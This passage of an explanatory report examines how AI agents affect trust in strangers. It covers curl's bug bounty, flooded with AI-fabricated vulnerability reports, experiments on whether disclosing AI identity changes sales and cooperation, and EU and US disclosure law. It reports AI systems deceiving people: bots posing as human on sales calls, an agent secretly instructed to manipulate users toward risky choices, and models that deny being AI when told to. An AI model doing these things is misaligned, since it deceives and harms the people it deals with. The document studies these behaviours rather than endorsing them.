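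The newest figures measure trust in voters' judgement rather than trust in strangers. In 2026, Gallup found that 51% of Americans had at least a fair amount of trust in the democratic judgement of the American people, down from 53% in 2025 and 54% in 2024, as Scribner (2026) reported in *Americans are losing faith in their fellow voters*. Changes that small could be due to chance, and people can lose faith in their fellow voters while still believing the strangers they deal with at work.

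Politics will also make the next GSS reading hard to interpret. The share of Americans who think the country is heading in the wrong direction rose from 62% in 2025 to 71% in 2026, according to PRRI's *Darkening Mood and Shifting Political Loyalties Ahead of Midterm Elections* (2026). If social trust has also fallen, growing pessimism about the country would explain the drop at least as well as AI would.

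### Why Americans became less trusting

Much of the long decline in trust came from less trusting generations replacing more trusting ones, which can lower the national average even if nobody changes their mind. Silver and colleagues report that 44% of Americans aged 65 and over say most people can be trusted, compared with 26% of those under 30, and that each recent generation has been less trusting than the one before.

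Researchers disagree about what made younger generations warier. Proposed causes include hostility between political parties, growing inequality, greater ethnic diversity, the decline of organised religion, the loss of shared news sources, and more time spent alone or online. Silver and colleagues say they can't show that any of these caused the decline. The internet isn't enough to cause a decline by itself, because trust rose by around ten points or more over two decades in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK, which also went online.

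One theory implies that AI agents would barely affect the survey figures for years. The political scientist Eric Uslaner argued that people learn general trust early, from their parents and a stable childhood, and don't keep revising it based on how strangers treat them. If he is right, a few deceptive calls won't change a 45-year-old mechanic's answer, and any effect would appear mainly among people who are children now. Silver and colleagues give experience more weight, since losing a job or facing discrimination can make adults less trusting, but those experiences are much worse than discovering that a customer was a machine.

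### Suspecting the writer

Experiments can look for smaller effects than national surveys can. In 2019, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed people profiles of Airbnb hosts. When participants believed that AI had written only some of the profiles, they trusted a host less if they suspected that AI had written that host's profile. The researchers called this the "replicant effect". Participants trusted hosts about as much when they believed that AI had written every profile as when they believed that people had. The distrust seems to have come from the comparison, perhaps because hosts seemed lazy or evasive if they used AI when others hadn't.

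In 2023, Jess Hohenstein and colleagues found something similar in live conversation. Pairs of people exchanged messages, and some could use AI-suggested replies. People who used the suggestions wrote more positively, and their partners felt closer to them. But partners gave people worse ratings when they *suspected* them of using the suggestions. The evidence for this second effect is weaker, because the researchers didn't control who suspected whom, and people may have been quicker to suspect partners they already disliked.

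More recent work suggests that people expect this kind of suspicion to spread. In *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Sadat Shirvani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 users of Facebook, X and LinkedIn about AI "clones" that would act for them online, for example by introducing them to new contacts or turning down awkward invitations. Interviewees liked the convenience but thought clones would make online communities more sceptical. Some had chatted with a clone of a friend, but most of the ideas existed only as drawings and descriptions, so the interviews are better evidence of what people fear than of what they would do.

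Suspicion doesn't always do harm. It didn't change the main results of Mutzner and colleagues' group game, and in *Labor market signals*, knowing about AI use led recruiters to value human-written letters more.

All this evidence concerns people's reactions to the writer or group in front of them. If a reader trusts a host less because the profile seems artificial, but trusts the next host as much as ever, her trust in strangers in general hasn't fallen. She is judging each host separately, though badly, given how often people mistake human writing for AI. A wider loss of trust would mean that she had also become warier of hosts who gave her no reason for suspicion. The experiments on Airbnb profiles and suggested replies didn't test for that.

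### How curl closed its bug bounty

When an organisation stops reading what strangers send it, that is sometimes clearer evidence of lost trust than survey answers are. In February 2023, the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking submissions after receiving about 500 machine-written stories and about 700 by people in less than three weeks. It reopened the following month.

The best-documented case is curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet. It has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and games consoles, according to *The pressure*, a 2026 post on daniel.haxx.se by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg. A security flaw in curl could therefore affect almost everyone. In April 2019 the project started a bug bounty, which paid strangers for finding such flaws. By the time it closed, the bounty had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed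 vulnerabilities.

Checking these reports took a lot of work. Stenberg wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) that curl was getting three or four a week in September 2025. Seven experienced maintainers handled them, and someone usually replied within an hour. Several maintainers could then spend a few hours to several days working out whether a report was right.

In earlier years, more than 15% of the reports described a real vulnerability. In 2025, fewer than 5% did, so the maintainers had to read more than twenty reports to find one, up from six or seven. At three or four reports a week, they found one about every six weeks at best.

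Many of the false reports were what Stenberg called "AI slop", detailed accounts of flaws that an AI model had made up. The sender could produce one with little effort and might win a reward, while the maintainers had to prove that the flaw didn't exist. Stenberg first tried gentler measures, which he described in a talk covered by LWN, a news site about free software. He asked reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Publicly shaming them helped a little.

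The bounty ended on 31 January 2026. Stenberg gave three reasons: the slop, a decline in the reports that people seemed to have written themselves, and reporters who argued endlessly that their finding was critical but wouldn't help fix it. He wrote that the false reports were "hampering our will to live". He hoped people would stop making things up if there was no money in it.

Stenberg also considered charging reporters a small fee, as others had once proposed charging for email. He decided against it because international payments and refunds would create more work, and because a fee would put off some people who had found real flaws.

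Money was probably only part of the attraction. Figures from HackerOne, the website that handled curl's reports, showed no similar surge at Ruby, Node and Rails, three other open-source projects that paid bounties. Daniel.haxx.se does not give a definite reason for the difference, but curl may simply have been more famous.

### When the reports became accurate

By April 2026, 15–16% of reports to curl were again describing real vulnerabilities, even though curl was getting twice as many reports as in 2025 and almost all of them involved AI (*High-Quality Chaos*, daniel.haxx.se, 2026). In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had been "practically gone" since the spring. All of the hundreds of reports he had received in recent months involved AI, and most were accurate, though far too long.

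Ending the rewards may have driven away some of the worst reporters. That can't be the whole explanation, because maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox, git and many other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend. Better AI models are the more likely cause. The maintainers had stopped assuming that a person had written each report, but that mattered much less once the reports were correct.

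But accurate reports nearly overwhelmed the maintainers. In one stretch of October 2026, about ten new reports arrived each day, according to *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026). If 15% were still real, that would be one or two real vulnerabilities a day and eight or nine other reports, some of them pointing to ordinary bugs. In 2025 the team had to reject only about three reports a week. The maintainers now didn't have enough hours to open every report, and Stenberg's wife told him for the first time that she was worried about how much he was working. The threshold model doesn't capture this problem because it covers only whether the average message is worth opening, which it was here.

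curl responded by changing how strangers may approach it. Since 26 October 2026, people have had to report minor flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw. Contributors may have only two proposed changes to the code open at a time, whether or not they use AI. And curl's reporting policy asks people to explain the problem briefly in their "own human voice".

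The curl project has meanwhile come to rely on some organisations it knows. Aisle, a security company that searches for flaws with AI, has found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or individual. Stenberg praised its people warmly in *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026). The maintainers also signed up for a free scanning service from Anthropic, which sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email in early November. Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that they confirmed five. That is one in nine, a lower rate than for strangers' reports in April. Stenberg didn't call the email slop, presumably in part because he had asked for the scan and knew whom to contact about its errors.

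### Three views of where trust is going

People who worry about AI and trust often predict different things. Some think AI agents are reducing people's trust in strangers generally. Others expect people to adapt and lose trust only in particular channels of communication. A third group thinks people are shifting their trust from strangers to institutions, online platforms or AI itself. The three views make different predictions about someone who has just found out that an AI agent deceived her by email.

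| View | Her trust in the next unknown emailer | Her trust in a stranger at the door | Her trust in institutions, platforms or AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust is being used up | Falls | Falls | Could go either way |
| People adapt | Falls, then partly recovers | Barely changes | Barely changes |
| Trust is moving | Falls | Falls | Rises |

Surveys give the first view little support so far. The American decline in trust began too long ago for AI agents to have caused most of it, and Pew's repeated questions show no fall between 2018 and early 2025. In one experiment, a trust game run by Jiang and colleagues, hidden bots led people to expect more of human strangers, not less. But very few people had dealt with an AI agent by early 2025, so the view is largely untested rather than refuted.

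The evidence best supports the view that people adapt. Americans told Pew that spam had made them trust email less, but they kept using it. *Clarkesworld* reopened to submissions within a month, and curl still accepts reports from anyone. But adapting takes time, much of it from people like Stenberg, who can't choose how many strangers write to them.

Other channels may not recover as curl did, because the claims they receive may be harder to check than a report of a security flaw. Stenberg says that reports now often come with code that triggers the problem, so the maintainers can run it. A garage has no such test for whether a caller owns a hatchback. Better AI models, which made curl's honest reporters more accurate, would also make a dishonest caller more convincing.

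### Does distrust of people become trust in AI?

An experiment supports the third view. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, November 2025) proposes that people who distrust other humans transfer their trust to AI, which seems more neutral or competent. The paper calls this "deferred trust".

In one study, 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia chose whom they would ask in 30 situations, such as wanting to know when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge on someone. The options were an AI such as ChatGPT, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. The students chose adults 35% of the time, AI 28% and peers 25%. They preferred AI for factual questions, choosing it 74% of the time in the group of nine situations where it did best. They preferred people for emotional and moral questions.

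Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas then trained a statistical model to predict who would choose AI in three of the situations where it was popular. Students who had said they trusted priests, peers and adults less were more likely to choose AI, as the theory predicts.

The model's predictions were poor, however. Given one student who chose AI and one who didn't, it correctly identified which was which only 54–63% of the time, depending on the situation, compared with 50% for random guessing. The paper emphasises another measure, average precision, on which the model scored 0.86–0.88. On this measure, random guessing would score about the same as the share of students who chose AI, and most students did in these situations.

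The title also claims more than the experiment can support. The students who trusted people less may have differed in other ways, and the experiment didn't try to change their trust and measure the effect. Asking ChatGPT instead of a priest when the light bulb was invented is little evidence that a student has lost trust in people. The students also weren't choosing whether to deal with strangers, so the results bear only indirectly on social trust.

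National polls don't show a simple transfer either. AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of Americans who used AI chatbots daily rose from 6% to 11% between 2024 and 2026, but the public remained sceptical of AI. In the same poll, the share with a high level of trust in information from federal agencies fell from 18% to 11%, which put the agencies below YouTube and social media (USAFacts, *America's public data has a trust problem. Now what?*, 2026).

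Party politics explains the loss of trust in federal agencies better than AI does. The share of Democrats with at least moderate trust in the agencies' information fell from 72% to 41% after the presidency changed hands, while among Republicans it rose from 26% to 49%.

Silver and colleagues found that 22% of Americans who say most people can be trusted also trust the federal government most of the time, compared with 11% of everyone else. If trust simply moved from people to institutions, one might expect those who distrust strangers to trust the government more.

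A narrower version of the third view is more plausible. curl's maintainers came to rely on Aisle, which had earned their trust by being right many times, but they didn't start trusting institutions or AI in general. Similarly, employers on Freelancer.com gave more weight to workers' ratings once careful cover letters stopped being informative. If more people respond this way, they will keep listening to established companies, and unknown ones will find it harder to get started.

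### What would tell the three apart

Ordinary polls will be slow to detect an effect. A Pew survey of about 9,500 people has a margin of error of 1.4 points, so a difference of less than about 2 points between two such surveys could be chance. The long decline in Americans' trust averaged roughly 4 points a decade. Even if AI agents doubled that rate, it would take about five years for the extra decline to reach 2 points. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would be more sensitive, especially if researchers also asked whether an AI had recently deceived them.

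An experiment could give an answer much sooner. Researchers could have some people bargain by text with an undisclosed AI agent and others with a person, then tell them which it was. A day later, all of them would decide how much money to entrust to a new stranger, whom they would meet either by text or face to face. If those who had bargained with the agent trusted the stranger less than the others did, but only by text, that would support adaptation. If they also trusted the stranger less face to face, that would suggest that trust in strangers is being used up or moving elsewhere. Having participants also choose between a stranger and an AI adviser would help to distinguish those two explanations.

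Google's AI doesn't phone businesses in five US states, which may have created a natural experiment. Researchers could compare how garages in those states and elsewhere treat unknown human callers, before and after the AI calls became common. Because Google's caller identifies itself as an AI, the comparison would show only how agents that disclose what they are affect trust.

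## What happens when an agent says it is an AI?

If an agent tells a mechanic at the start of a call that it is an AI, she can decide how much time to give it. The agent's principal may have a reason to avoid disclosure, because people often buy less from a machine and cooperate less with it. The effect depends on what the agent is doing. Disclosure has sharply reduced sales in sales calls but made little or no difference in some other settings.

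### The price of honesty on a sales call

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) measured how disclosure affects sales in *Machines versus Humans*, using highly structured sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. Customers were randomly assigned to a human worker or a bot. Bots that did not disclose they were bots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When customers were told before the conversation that the caller was a bot, purchases fell by about 80%.

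Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, though it sold as well as proficient workers when customers weren't told what it was. Luo's own business school, the Fox School of Business, gave companies the lesson in the headline of a 2020 article, *Chatbots can help improve sales*, adding the condition that they don't reveal the chatbot.

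Suppose a company's AI agent makes 1,000 calls at a cent each and sells to 100 people without saying it is an AI, earning the company $20 a sale. Disclosure would cut sales to about 20 and cost the company about $1,600. But the company could win those sales back by calling five times as many people, for only $40 more. If there are plenty of people left to call, a company that has to disclose may simply make more calls. Recipients would then know that an AI was calling, but more people would get unwanted calls.

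### Taking advantage of a machine

Sales calls are an extreme case because the customer hasn't asked for them. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on cooperation instead. In it, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each gains by not cooperating. Some played with a person and some with a bot. The researchers told about half of each group the truth about their partner and lied to the rest.

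People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans, mainly because cooperation between humans declined as the game went on. But believing that a partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, which cancelled the bots' advantage. People also cooperated less with a human they believed to be a bot, so the label itself reduced cooperation, and 50 rounds of experience didn't change that. Telling another 190 people that they would do better if they treated the bot like a human didn't help either. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a similar result for art, in which 565 people rated the same paintings as less beautiful and less meaningful when they were labeled as the work of an AI.

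Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ask whether people might agree to let bots pass as human, since players who cooperated more also tended to earn more. People would have to accept this as a general policy, because a bot that asked permission each time would give itself away. The researchers compare this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen. The comparison doesn't suit phone calls very well, because a violinist's sex has no bearing on how well she plays, but a garage has good reason to care whether an enquiry comes from a driver phoning two garages or an agent phoning ten.

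People can treat a machine badly even if they trust it. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments. In one, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player could give both of them 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Second players expected AI partners to trust them about as often as human partners would (83% for AI, 79% for humans), but they were far less likely to repay an AI's trust than a human's.

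| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken, where both get nothing if neither cooperates | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt, where cheating a cooperative partner doesn't pay | 86% | 80% |

The difference in the stag hunt could be due to chance, so people seem to have treated the AI worse mainly when they could profit from doing so. They felt guilty about exploiting humans but not about exploiting AI. This may be harder for an agent's principal to deal with than distrust, because a tiler who expects a customer's agent to keep its word might still feel free to break her own.

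Those results came from the United States. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan. The Japanese participants cooperated with AI as much as with humans, and felt as bad about exploiting AI as about exploiting humans. The Japanese data date from 2021, before ChatGPT, so experience with recent chatbots doesn't explain the difference between the countries.

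An agent usually acts for somebody, so cheating it may cost a real person money. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, using five games in which ChatGPT made decisions for real participants. People trusted their partner 74% of the time when the partner made the decision and 62% of the time when ChatGPT did. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell from 56% to 49%. Having ChatGPT reflect the preferences of the person it acted for didn't help.

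The experiment also gave participants a chance to hide their use of AI. They handed 41% of their decisions to ChatGPT when the other player couldn't find out and 38% when the other player would know. The temptation to hide was therefore small, but these people were playing a few games for modest sums, and a company making a million sales calls has much more to gain from hiding its use of AI.

### Has the penalty shrunk?

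Comparing the experiments by date is unreliable. Disclosure lowered cooperation by 13 points in the 2021 prisoner's dilemma and by 7 points in Dvorak and colleagues' later version, but the AI in the later version had a real person behind it, which could explain the difference. Nobody seems to have repeated the sales experiment with a current AI caller.

*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2025) reports the closest comparison, an experiment in which a voice bot phoned 11,000 truck drivers on behalf of a truck-sharing platform. Disclosure at the start of the call reduced the chance of a response by about 11%, far less than the 80% fall in purchases. The effect may be smaller because the drivers already dealt with the platform, the call might bring them work, and responding to a call is a smaller step than buying something. Familiarity with ChatGPT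 probably doesn't explain the difference, since the article's reference number suggests that the researchers submitted it in 2022.

The best evidence of a change comes from *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), in which 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. People who couldn't talk to the AI cooperated in 49% of rounds. Cooperation rose to 84% with a single chat before each game and to 85% with a chat before every round. People who chatted every round with another human cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who did so with the AI, though the gap had largely disappeared by the last three games.

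Players also seemed to be more forgiving of the AI. The most common strategy against a human was to copy the other player's last move, while against the AI it was to cooperate whatever it did. Anwar and Georgalos think one chat was enough because the AI was predictable. It opened by cooperating in at least nine games out of ten and rarely cheated first.

This is encouraging for agents that disclose they are AIs, but it doesn't show that the penalty has gone. All the human pairs could chat, so the experiment couldn't compare how people treat a silent AI and a silent human. The players also faced the same partner for several rounds, so cheating in one round could hurt them in later ones. A garage may deal with an agent only once, so it may have less to lose by quoting an inflated price.

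In some settings people may even prefer an AI. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made the final decisions, and applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. According to Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*, nearly 80% of applicants who could choose picked the AI, and many, especially women, said they felt less judged. However, the experiment compared an AI with a human, not an AI that disclosed it was an AI with one that didn't. Applicants also want the interview, while most people who get a sales call don't want the call.

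Evidence is mixed on whether familiarity with AI reduces the penalty. Luo and colleagues found a smaller penalty among customers with experience of AI, but Dvorak and colleagues found that experience with ChatGPT made no significant difference. The penalty differs greatly between settings, which suggests that what the recipient wants from the conversation matters more than how used to AI she is.

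### Owning up and getting caught

A person who uses AI faces a similar choice about whether to say so. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people trust someone less after learning that he used AI. Their article *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility* says they ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students trusted a professor 16% less if he disclosed using AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less if its adverts disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less if he disclosed using it. Trust fell even among people who used AI often, and neither softer phrasing nor compulsory disclosure prevented the loss.

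Schilke and Reimann attribute this to legitimacy, meaning that people see AI use as departing from how the work should be done. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that the loss of trust was smaller among people who thought well of AI.

According to the researchers' article for the University of Arizona, trust falls further when others expose someone's AI use than when the person discloses it. This gives people a reason to disclose it, but only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose disclosure lowers trust in a firm by 18 points and exposure would lower it by 30. On average, silence loses the firm less trust unless the chance of exposure is above 18/30, or 60%. For an AI agent that passes as human most of the time, the chance may be much lower.

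The firm in this example also has a reputation to lose. By contrast, an AI caller that will never phone the same garage again loses almost nothing if the mechanic later realizes it was a machine.

### Saying "AI" and saying why

When people already know they are talking to an AI, telling them again does very little. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Participants saw either no label, a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, or that label together with the bot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

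People who saw no label moved 12.6 points towards the bot's position on a 100-point scale, and those who saw the AI label moved 13.1. People who could read the bot's instructions moved only 6.3 points. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties for it, so a campaign has good reason to prefer the AI label to disclosing the instructions.

The plain label failed partly because 98–99% of participants in every group realised they were talking to an AI. The experiment therefore can't show how a label would affect someone who had taken the agent for a person, but it is good evidence of what happens once people know. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result among 2,800 people who discussed a personal dispute with a flattering chatbot. Labels changed what they thought of the chatbot, but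 it influenced them just as much.

A vague warning about motives may not be enough either. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an online shopping experiment in which some shoppers learned beforehand that the chatbot would promote certain products, and those products carried a "Sponsored" label. After a full explanation of the manipulation, sales of the promoted products fell by 5 percentage points among these shoppers and by nearly the same amount among those who had seen no warning. This suggests that shoppers had learned little from the warning.

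In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested much more detailed warnings. They had 488 Americans ask for advice from an AI agent with secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as taking big risks with their money. About half saw a notice after the agent's third reply that the agent could be manipulative. Tags then marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and clicking a tag showed the phrase, the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

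On a 100-point scale, people without the warnings moved 15.3 points towards the belief the agent was promoting, while those with the warnings moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. People without the warnings also rated the agent's intentions as better, at an average of 5.02 out of 7 compared with 3.51. The warnings had a smaller effect on whether people planned to follow the advice. Even with the warnings on screen, about 40% of people's messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the agent's motives.

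After the researchers told everyone at the end what the agent had been doing, both groups also trusted AI assistants in general less than they had at the start. The belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had seen the warnings. This comes close to directly measuring how one dishonest agent reduces trust in other AI systems. Smith and colleagues asked about trust in other people beforehand but not afterwards, so their results can't show whether suspicion spread to human strangers.

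The warnings could be so specific because the agent had to record its next tactic before writing each reply. A real manipulator wouldn't hand over that record. When Smith and colleagues had another AI model infer the tactics from the text alone, its answers matched those of human judges barely more often than chance, and the judges agreed only moderately with each other. For now, this kind of disclosure works only if whoever runs the agent cooperates.

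### At the start, on request or afterwards

Luo and colleagues found that sales fell less when disclosure came late. That suits the seller, but by then the customer has given her time, and perhaps her sympathy, to a caller she thought was a person. Only disclosure at the start lets recipients decide how to treat the call before the conversation begins.

The wording and delivery of an early disclosure can reduce its negative effects. Xu and colleagues' bot did better when it used fillers such as "um", and UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design* reports that they helped about as much when the bot had disclosed that it was a bot. This may be a reasonable compromise, since the driver knows the truth and the call goes more smoothly. But the drivers also told the more human-sounding bot more about themselves, so disclosure doesn't stop a friendly voice from affecting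 people. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports that a one-line note about AI use in news articles left readers' trust about the same as no note did, while a detailed note lowered it.

Alternatively, an AI could admit what it is whenever somebody asks. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) recommend this as a minimum in *Disclosure by Design*, because it doesn't spoil role-playing games for people who enjoy them and because a phone call has no screen to show a label. They asked six AI models 20 versions of the question. Most models nearly always admitted to being an AI when their only instruction was to be a helpful assistant. Giving a model a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, often cut the rate to below 50%. When told not to say they were AIs, the models admitted it less than 1.5% of the time.

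Adding an instruction to always disclose when asked didn't fix this. Models with both instructions still disclosed that they were AIs less than 25% of the time. Several of the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may be harder to stop from disclosing this. Gausen and colleagues suggest training models to disclose even when instructed not to, which should be possible because developers already train models to refuse other requests regardless of instructions.

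Even a model that always answered truthfully would protect only people who ask, and most of the replies in the *RealityTest* survey included no direct question. Someone who hears a copy of her grandson's voice begging for help is even less likely to ask whether she is talking to a machine.

Telling people afterwards helps, but less than warning them during the conversation. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, people who learned about the manipulation only at the end lowered their opinion of the agent's advice, but they still rated it more highly than people who had seen the warnings did.

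### What silence comes to mean

If some agents announce themselves, people may assume that a caller who doesn't is human. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect with news headlines. When some false headlines carried warnings, people found the headlines without warnings more believable.

Suppose a mechanic gets 100 calls, 60 from people and 40 from AI agents. All the people and 30 of the agents are honest, and the other 10 agents are fraudulent. If only the honest agents say they are AIs, 70 unlabelled callers remain. Of these, 86% are human, up from 60% of all callers, so the mechanic is right to think that an unlabelled caller is more likely to be a person. But 14% are fraudulent, up from 10%, because the honest agents are no longer in the group. She should therefore trust unlabelled callers slightly less, but she will trust them more if she takes the missing label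 as a sign of honesty.

No experiment seems to have tested this with AI callers or emailers, and the related evidence is mixed. Dvorak and colleagues' participants treated a partner who might have been using ChatGPT just like a human, even though they expected other people to use it secretly. This suggests that people already trust unlabelled agents almost as much as they would trust a person, so labelling other agents could hardly increase that trust. But *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes online bookselling, where any book can come under suspicion because it is unclear who wrote what. Reliable labels might spare honest human authors some of that suspicion.

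People also have to notice that a label is missing. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 29.5% of those who saw no AI label later remembered seeing one. A phone call that opens with "I'm an AI" is harder to misremember, but people may not notice whether an email has a small label at the bottom.

### Which assumptions disclosure protects

If the agent says it is an AI, the mechanic knows her caller isn't human. She can save her sympathy for people who might appreciate it, and she won't feel foolish later for having mistaken the agent for a person. The disclosure may not make the call more welcome, as Rob Pike's reaction to a clearly labelled email showed.

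To judge whether somebody is accountable, she needs to know whom the agent is calling for. "I'm calling for Ms Lopez, who will bring the car in herself" tells her whom to bill for a missed appointment, if it is true, but "I'm an AI" does not. To judge whether the agent is acting in good faith, she needs to know what it is trying to do, and the experiments with hidden instructions suggest that this is the information that changes how people respond. It is also the information that a dishonest principal has most reason to falsify. An agent collecting prices for the garage across the road could truthfully say that it is an AI, falsely add that it is calling for a customer with worn brake pads, and get its quote.

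## What do disclosure laws require, and whom do they miss?

Since 2 August 2026, most AI agents that deal with people in the European Union have had to disclose that they are AI. The United States has no such general rule. A few states require disclosure in some sales or election campaigns, and federal law requires most callers to get consent before using an artificial voice in calls to cellphones. These laws work best against identifiable companies with something to lose. Several of the American laws don't protect businesses such as the garage.

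### The European rule

Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers disclosure. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with an AI. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and offers or uses it under their own name. Providers don't have to do this where it would be obvious that the system is an AI to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". Systems that the law authorises for investigating crime are mostly exempt too.

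American companies that sell tools for building agents generally leave disclosure to their customers, but Article 50(1) doesn't allow this in the EU. However, it puts no separate duty on a business that merely uses an agent. A sales company that switches off its supplier's disclosure may therefore not be breaking Article 50(1), unless it has changed the system enough to become a provider. It could still be breaking EU consumer law against misleading customers.

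The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), adopted in July, give the details, but they aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means. The Commission wants the "obvious" exception to cover only cases where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt. A coding assistant for professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot that customers might take for a person does not. The Commission also notes that people can know AI agents exist without recognising one. That fits the group-chat experiment by Yan and colleagues, in which people called most of their AI teammates human or weren't sure. An agent that phones the general public probably couldn't rely on the exception.

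On a phone call, the agent should say at the start that it is an AI. A distinctive tone isn't enough by itself, and neither is calling the agent an "assistant" or mentioning AI in the terms and conditions. An email from an agent could carry a label at the top. One clear notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice or conversations with children.

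The system must also disclose that it is an AI when somebody asks or seems confused about whether it is one. In Gausen and colleagues' tests, models instructed to hide this almost never admitted it, so a provider that lets customers write such instructions needs to take further steps to comply.

Companies outside the EU must comply if they offer their systems there or if people in the EU use the output, unless that use is incidental and unforeseeable. The rules also cover free, open-source AI systems. Providers must also mark AI-generated audio and text so that software can detect it. According to the European Commission (2026), providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add those marks, but they had no extra time to start telling people that they were dealing with AI.

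The maximum fine for breaking the rule is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower, so one with a turnover of €1 million risks at most €30,000. In the earlier sales example, not disclosing the AI was worth about $1.60 a call, so the company could earn back that fine in roughly 20,000 calls. Regulators also have other powers over products that break the rules, and an order to withdraw its AI caller might worry the company more than the fine.

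### Agents that act for somebody else

The guidelines directly address agents that make bookings, handle correspondence, negotiate or buy things. The European Commission wants these agents to disclose both that they are AI and "the person on whose behalf they are acting", partly for the sake of accountability. A mechanic who got a call with these disclosures would learn that the caller wasn't human and who was responsible for it. That addresses two of her three assumptions, but she would still have to trust that the caller was acting in good faith.

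She would also benefit from the rule even though the agent is contacting her business. The duty covers interactions with natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies, and the Commission counts people representing a company as natural persons.

The requirement to name the principal has a weaker legal basis than the rest, because Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. A provider could argue that the Commission has added a duty the legislators left out, and the Court of Justice might agree.

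It is also unclear how much an agent would have to reveal. Google's calling agent in the United States doesn't give the customer's name or contact details when it asks for prices. A customer comparing ten garages has a decent reason not to give her name to all of them. If the agent said only "I'm calling for a customer," it would protect her privacy, but the mechanic would learn almost nothing about who is accountable.

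Providers often can't predict whom an agent will interact with. An agent told to order brake pads might fill in a web form, or it might chat with a salesperson. In such cases, the Commission wants providers to design the agent to disclose that it is an AI whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a human.

A message needs no AI notice if a person has properly reviewed it and sent it. Someone whose agent drafts 500 pitches can therefore omit the notice if they read each pitch before sending it, but not if the agent sends them on its own. The hard case is a person who clicks "send" 500 times without reading anything. The Commission says that the mere possibility of human review doesn't remove the need for a notice, but a recipient can't tell from the email how carefully anyone read it.

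American regulators face a similar problem with text messages. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) includes a request from Joe Shields that the FCC treat a system as an automatic dialler if it uses a "perfunctory human being" only to click a button that sends thousands of texts an hour.

The EU rule exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in spoken conversation, which disclosure would ruin. But a repeat of the University of Zurich's experiment on r/changemyview might also qualify. Its subjects would then depend on research ethics committees and other laws for protection, and the university stood by its approval of the original study.

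### Three American states

California passed the first well-known American law on undisclosed bots, SB 1001, in 2018. It is much narrower than Article 50. California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* makes it illegal to use a bot online to mislead someone in California about whether it is human, but only if the aim is also to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the message to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses that the bot is a bot is not liable under the section.

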